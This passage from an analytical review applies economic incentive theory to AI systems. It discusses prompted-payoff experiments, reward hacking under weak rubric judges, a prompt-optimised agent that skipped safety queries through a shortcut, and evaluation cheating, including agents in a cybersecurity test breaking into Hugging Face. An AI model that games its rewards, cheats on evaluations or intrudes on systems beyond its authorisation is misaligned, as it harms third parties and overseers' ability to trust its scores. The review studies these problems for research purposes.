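The lower target removed mostly worthless queries, although its effect on useful ones is imprecisely estimated. The 95% confidence interval for that effect runs from a loss of about 12 to a gain of about 6.

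This is a fairly good test of one multitask prediction, because the researchers observed both the rewarded count and some of the work it was supposed to support. Weakening the incentive on the count reduced gaming without a clear loss of useful queries. The rise in sales also fits a model in which filling the quota competes with selling. However, Gong and colleagues can't tell whether employees saved time, used the assistant better or avoided a rush at the end of the month. If a filler query takes a minute, 26 fewer save less than half an hour a month, which seems too little to explain 7% more sales.

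The sales estimate also covers only eight branches. The study doesn't record whether employees used or checked the assistant's answers, so it tests how people respond to a target for AI use, not how carefully they supervise AI. It doesn't show that the company should have had no target, because the first mandate took effect everywhere at once and coincided with a large increase in first-time use.

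### Automating one of two tasks

If production and checking are cost substitutes in the 1991 cost function, taking production away from a worker makes checking easier, because each unit of production she no longer does lowers her marginal cost of checking by C₁₂. *Automation and Task Allocation Under Asymmetric Information* (Valenzuela-Stookey, 2025) shows that, across a whole workforce, taking a task away can make the remaining work harder if the firm doesn't know which tasks its workers dislike.

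In this model, the firm can observe workers' effort but not their preferences. Each unit of task A imposes a burden of θ_A on a worker, each unit of task B imposes a burden of θ_B, and only she knows these numbers. Wages are fixed. The firm offers a menu of jobs, each with some amount of A and B, and every worker picks the least burdensome. No worker will accept a total burden above a limit.

For example, suppose two workers, Ann and Bob, each have a limit of 3. Ann's costs per unit are 1 for A and 3 for B, and Bob's are the reverse. If the firm offers one job with 3 units of A and another with 3 units of B, each worker picks the task they mind less, and the firm gets 3 units of both. Now a machine takes over A. If the firm knew the workers' preferences, it could ask Ann for 1 unit of B and Bob for 3, a total of 4. Since it doesn't, Bob can choose whatever job it offers Ann, so it gets only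 1 unit from each. Automating A has therefore reduced the amount of B the firm gets from 3 units to 2.

Before automation, Ann could choose task A, which let the firm ask Bob to do more of B. If their preferences differed only slightly, with costs of 1 and 1.1, automating A would instead raise the possible amount of B from 3 units to about 5.5. More generally, Valenzuela-Stookey finds that automation lowers the firm's marginal cost of getting both tasks done by workers when private information matters little. When private information matters enough, some increases in automation raise the marginal cost of one task, and firms then tend to leave workers with a more even mix of the two.

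If task A is drafting and task B is checking, a firm that automates all the drafting might find checkers harder to assign. This is an application of the theory rather than a finding. The model has only two tasks, and the paper doesn't test it on data. The model's main version has a single firm, but the same job menus remain optimal when several firms compete for workers and wages adjust.

### Two studies of software developers

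Programming is a good setting for studying these effects because AI can write code quickly and much of the checking leaves little trace. He et al. (July 2026) studied 802 developers under a mandate to double their output. In the multitask model, such a mandate acts like a stronger incentive for production and should draw effort away from reviewing and testing. Output figures alone can't test this prediction, because they would rise whether or not developers neglected their checks. A test also needs a separate measure of checking or defects, and a comparison with developers who have the same AI tools but no mandate.

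Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's September 2026 account, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* An employer who paid for coding activity would therefore have greatly overestimated the gain.

One would expect the gap between activity and releases if code became easier to write but not to check, but the gap doesn't show that developers neglected their checks. Developers who tested every line would also release software more slowly than they wrote it, and downloads depend on whether anyone wants another program. None of the three figures measures effort spent on checking or how that effort responds to pay, so they support the premise that output has become a worse guide to value, but not the model's account of incentives.

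## Experiments on and observations of AI systems

A researcher can tell a language model in its prompt that it earns points for certain actions. The model never receives the points, and the experiment doesn't change the model. A developer can also change the reward used to train the model. Wang and Huang claim that rewards draw effort away from unscored qualities during training, so only experiments that change the training reward can test their claim. Prompted experiments test the narrower question of whether a trained model follows incentives described in its prompt.

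### Payoffs described in a prompt

*Of Models and Tin Men* (Phelps and Ranson, 2023) reports an early experiment on delegation to AI. A model acted as a shopping assistant for a customer after a company had given it other instructions, which stood in for the values a developer trains into a model. In some tests, the model overrode a preference stated in its prompt.

Kirshner, Pan and Wu had language models play both sides of a contract in *The AI Agent's Dilemma* (2025). The principals could offer an incentive contract, rely on trust or promise a bonus, and the agents then chose how much costly effort to make. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) reports that the principals in that experiment preferred enforceable incentive contracts to trust, and that more deliberation brought behaviour closer to the theoretical equilibrium.

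Malenfant's own experiment builds on Holmström's 1982 model of teams, in which each member bears the full cost of its effort but gets only a share of what the team produces. An agent can answer an easy question of its own and earn 0.35. Or it can pay a cost c to find out which option is dangerous for another agent and pass on a warning. If the warning works, the team earns 1, of which the first agent gets a share α. Helping therefore pays the agent more only if

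α > 0.35 + c.

Below that boundary, helping still raises the team's total but lowers the agent's own payoff. The agent has one unit of effort and two uses for it, so the problem resembles the 1991 case of interchangeable hours, where all the effort goes to the better-paid task.

Malenfant tested five models: GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, Nemotron-3 Ultra from Nvidia, Muse Spark 1.1 from Meta, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 from Anthropic. Each made 3,015 decisions, 45 for each of 67 combinations of cost and share. A script played the other agent, so a model's expectations about its partner couldn't affect the result. Malenfant used separate questions to check whether the models understood which action paid more, and each model answered at least 99.7% of the questions correctly. The table gives the percentage of decisions in which each model helped.

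| Model | All cases where helping pays less | Helping pays 0.05 less | Equal pay | Helping pays 0.05 more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | 68.9 | 100 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 99.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3 | 14.8 | 100 | 100 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 |
| Fable 5 | 97.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 |

Sol and Nemotron behaved almost exactly like the agent in the theory. The other three models often gave up some of their own payoff to help. Claude Opus 4.8 helped more often when the sacrifice was larger. It helped in 15% of cases when helping reduced its payoff by 0.05, and in about 67% when its share of the team's earnings was zero and helping reduced its payoff by at least 0.35. A fixed concern for the other agent would not explain this pattern, because it would lead the model to help less often as the sacrifice grew.

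The prompts may explain part of this. They showed the payoff from each action, so a model could follow the incentive just by picking the larger number. They also required a one-line reason that included a check on safety or format, which may have led some models to put safety first. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) tested language models in repeated social dilemmas and found that certain moral framings were strongly associated with how morally the models acted.

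The results also changed when one model played both agents, with equal shares. When c is below 0.30, the pair does better if both help. But when c is above 0.15, each agent gains by answering its own question, even if the other helps. Sol helped 99% of the time when c was 0.15, 70% at 0.30 and 4% at 0.40. It therefore roughly followed the pair's joint payoff, although it had followed its own payoff with a scripted partner. Fable 5 had almost always helped the scripted partner, but now it helped 56% of the time when c was 0 and 6% when c was 0.15. A developer who had seen only one version would have badly predicted how either model behaved in the other.

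With ten agents and a cost of 0.10, Sol still helped 96% of the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 helped 15% of the time, down from 90% with two agents. Both outcomes are consistent with theory. Helping is worthwhile for an agent only if it expects each of the others to help with a probability of about 99%, so there is one equilibrium in which all agents help and another in which none do.

Many failures by smaller models probably had nothing to do with incentives, though a researcher who looked only at the team's results might have mistaken them for shirking. Of the 14 open-weight models Malenfant tested, 11 completed the joint task less often than a program that picked valid actions at random. Some could hardly play the game. Mistral NeMo 12B, for instance, followed the required format only 7% of the time.

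Because the partner was scripted, the payoffs weren't random, so these results provide no evidence about the coefficient of risk aversion, r. The cost was also only stated in the prompt, whereas in Sreenivas and Larson's simulations a learning algorithm adjusted its behaviour to the payoffs it had earned.

### Instructions optimised for a score

Malenfant also let models improve their own prompts using a method called GEPA. The model reviews a sample of its attempts and their scores, then rewrites its prompt to score higher. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same.

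Rewriting the prompts raised the success rate of Muse Spark's team from 22% to 100%, but the share of cases in which the model looked up the danger fell from 51% to 0.3%. In the original set-up, the dangerous option always appeared most valuable. No prompt mentioned this pattern, but the optimised instructions were to choose the second most valuable option. The team's success rate fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed the pattern, and to zero when the pattern was reversed.

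The score rewarded correct final choices and deducted points for each query, so skipping the queries was efficient as long as the pattern held. The designer wanted agents to find out about dangers and warn each other, but the score gave no credit for doing this by itself.

An alternative method, CREDIT, rewards a query only if it improves the result compared with not making it. It also trains on sets of cases that look identical but have different dangerous options, so no rule based on appearances can succeed in all of them. After this training, Muse Spark made every query and succeeded every time, with or without the pattern. This comes close to testing the effect of the reward itself, but CREDIT also changed the training cases, so the comparison can't separate the two effects.

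### Judges that make predictable mistakes

Developers can use rubrics to train a model on open-ended questions. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for answers to one question. A second AI system, the judge, decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions. For each subject, they trained one copy with a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) and another with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), keeping all other settings the same. At regular intervals, they took the criteria for which the model had just started to earn credit and had three stronger models check whether its answers met them.

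With the weak judge, the share of new credit that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science questions. The weak judge tended to give credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or merely touched on the right topic. These mistakes distort effort just as the shop's takings did when they overstated effort on certain days, because a model can learn when a judge will be too generous.

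The copy trained with the weak judge also did worse on HealthBench, a separate medical test. Its score peaked at training step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other copy was still improving at the end. Utility can also rise and then fall in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, but here errors in the judging caused at least part of the fall.

*MetaRubric* (2026) reports a similar divergence for a model trained on HealthBench with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The training reward rose while the scores from three stronger judges fell, and throughout training the reward included credit for information missing from the answers. A model whose reward rises while its quality falls therefore hasn't necessarily moved effort from unscored to scored qualities. It may instead be getting more and more credit for scored qualities that its answers lack.

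### Qualities that the rubric omits or underweights

A better judge didn't solve the whole problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues asked strong judges to apply the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers, but judges without a rubric preferred the answers from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less factually correct, concise and relevant. Every criterion in these data sets had a positive weight, meaning it described something desirable, so an extra claim might earn credit and would rarely lose any.

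This is close to the multitask prediction, with the untrained model corresponding to the worker on a fixed wage. Judges without a rubric rated the model trained with this reward below the untrained model. But Mahmoud and colleagues varied the accuracy of the judge, not which qualities the rubric covered. Their evidence about omitted qualities is only that rewards for including things correlated with longer answers packed with claims and with lower overall ratings.

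In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) changed the weights of the criteria used to score answers to chat questions. They sorted the criteria into five groups, such as factual reliability and communication style, and tracked each while training the model Qwen3-4B. The total reward rose steadily, but scores on the conciseness criteria fell. These criteria made up a third of the weight for communication style, which had a low weight in the total. The model had learned to list redundant or irrelevant material to meet more of the other criteria.

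They then trained the model again with equal weights. For each group of criteria, their method compares an answer with other answers to the same question and puts the result on a common scale before averaging. The table's scores for trained models are averages over the last third of training. The fourth column shows results for an existing method that ignores a random half of the criteria each time it calculates the reward.

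| Test | Before training | Original weights | Random half ignored | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2.0 (chat) | 61.8 | 67.4 | 69.5 | 72.5 |
| ResearchQA (science) | 60.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 | 83.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.4 | 40.7 | 45.0 | 49.7 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 34.6 | 53.8 | 55.3 | 55.7 |

Equal weights also slowed the loss of conciseness. The improvement was smallest in medicine, where the original weights were already the most even. Both results are to be expected if the model was directing its effort towards whatever carried the most weight.

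Other results fit that explanation less well. The original total reward rose at almost the same pace under equal weights. If the model had been dividing a fixed amount of effort, improving the neglected qualities should have taken effort from the criteria with more weight and lowered that total. Conciseness seems to have required little or no extra effort, so scarce effort is probably not the main reason the model neglected it before.

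The improvement from ignoring a random half of the criteria is puzzling for the same reason. If the criteria have equal weights, the average score over all possible halves is the same as the full score, so a system that maximised its expected reward would behave the same way whether it was scored on half the criteria or all of them. The improvement must therefore come from how training works. For example, the random selection may stop the model from fitting particular criteria too closely. The gain from equal weights might also come partly from training.

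To account for qualities that no criterion covers, Xia and colleagues added the score of a model trained to predict human preferences, after removing the part that could be predicted from the rubric scores. In the chat tests, they found that this worked better than training on either signal alone or on a simple combination of the two. The added score plays the same role as the survey on after-sales care that supplements the shop's takings.

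*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) identifies another problem with adding up criteria. Each criterion carries a fixed share of the reward however hard it is to meet, so a model can gain reward by meeting the easy ones and skipping the one that matters. The paper proposes grouping related criteria and rewarding a group only if the answer meets all of them. Suppose a group has three criteria and the model meets each of the first two with a probability of 0.5. Learning to meet the third is then worth only 0.25 of the group's weight, compared with 0.81 if the probabilities are 0.9. Meeting a criterion is therefore worth more when the model already meets the others, as in the earlier example of work that was worthless if either task was left undone.

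To test effort shifting directly, researchers could train several copies of one model, permanently leaving a different, randomly chosen quality out of each copy's reward. They would then use the same accurate judge to compare the copies on the omitted qualities. None of the rubric experiments does this, although the change of weights comes close. Hong and colleagues did something similar with factory workers, paying them for quantity and secretly checking quality.

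These experiments also don't vary the number of tools, so they can't test Wang and Huang's prediction that more tools make unscored qualities worse. Wang and Huang derive the prediction from assumptions and support it with accounts from practitioners. One of these practitioners, Lin, a former lead of the team behind the Qwen models, wrote in 2026 that reward hacking becomes much more dangerous once a model has meaningful access to tools. To test the prediction, researchers could train copies of a model with different numbers of tools but the same evaluation budget. They would also need copies trained without a reward, because jobs with more tools may be harder, and quality could then fall without any shift of effort.

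### Cheating in evaluations

Observations of finished systems are more realistic than these experiments but harder to interpret. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model had cheated. METR said the figures were not robust.

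In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, rather than to steal the answers.

Both cases show a gap between a score and its purpose, but not how strongly a reward was driving the system or how hard honest work was for it. The agent discussed earlier inflates its measured performance by m = sα, where s is how easy inflation is and α is the strength of the incentive. If m is 2, then α could be 2 and s could be 1, or α could be 0.5 and s could be 4. To tell these apart, a researcher has to change the incentive and keep everything else the same. The risk-aversion coefficient r doesn't appear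 in the formula, so even a complete record of an agent's cheating wouldn't show how risk-averse it is.

The incentive is also unclear. An evaluation score isn't normally a training reward, and the system being tested gains nothing from a high one. If the agents cared about the score, they must have cared before the evaluation began, perhaps because high scores had earned rewards in earlier training. By METR's count, about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. All were taking the same evaluation, so the score alone doesn't explain why some joined and others didn't. The agents had also exchanged messages, so the 700 aren't independent observations.

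At least two other explanations could account for the same conduct. The text from which language models learn contains many descriptions of people cheating in tests and breaking into computers, and a model may be imitating them. The instructions may also have been at fault, for instance by asking for a result without clearly ruling out some ways of getting it. Each explanation suggests a different comparison:

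| Explanation | Comparison | Expected result if it is the main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier rewards for high scores | Copies trained with and without credit for cheating | The copy without credit cheats much less |
| Imitation of training text | The same model before and after reinforcement learning | The model already cheats before it |
| Faulty instructions | The same model with vague and with explicit limits | Explicit limits end most of the cheating |

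The rubric experiments include a comparison of the first sort. Undeserved credit became more common during training with the weak judge but not with the strong one. Imitation can't explain that difference, because both copies started from the same model and learned from the same questions. METR's findings about GPT-5.6 Sol and the Hugging Face incident lack such a comparison. The causes may also combine, since a model could learn a method of cheating from text and use it more often because a reward encouraged it.

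Even very consistent behaviour wouldn't show what a system is pursuing. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) cites several experiments in which language models behaved as if they were maximising expected utility, but adds that nobody can be sure what such systems are optimising. Wang and Huang suggest a related test, in which researchers would vary how many tokens a system can spend and what each use of them costs, then check whether a single objective could explain all its choices. Passing this test would support treating the system as an agent that maximises something, but the objective could still be the developer's, the evaluation's or neither. To estimate how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour, they propose comparing its behaviour during evaluation with its behaviour otherwise. That comparison works only if researchers can observe the system without its recognising that they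 are evaluating it.
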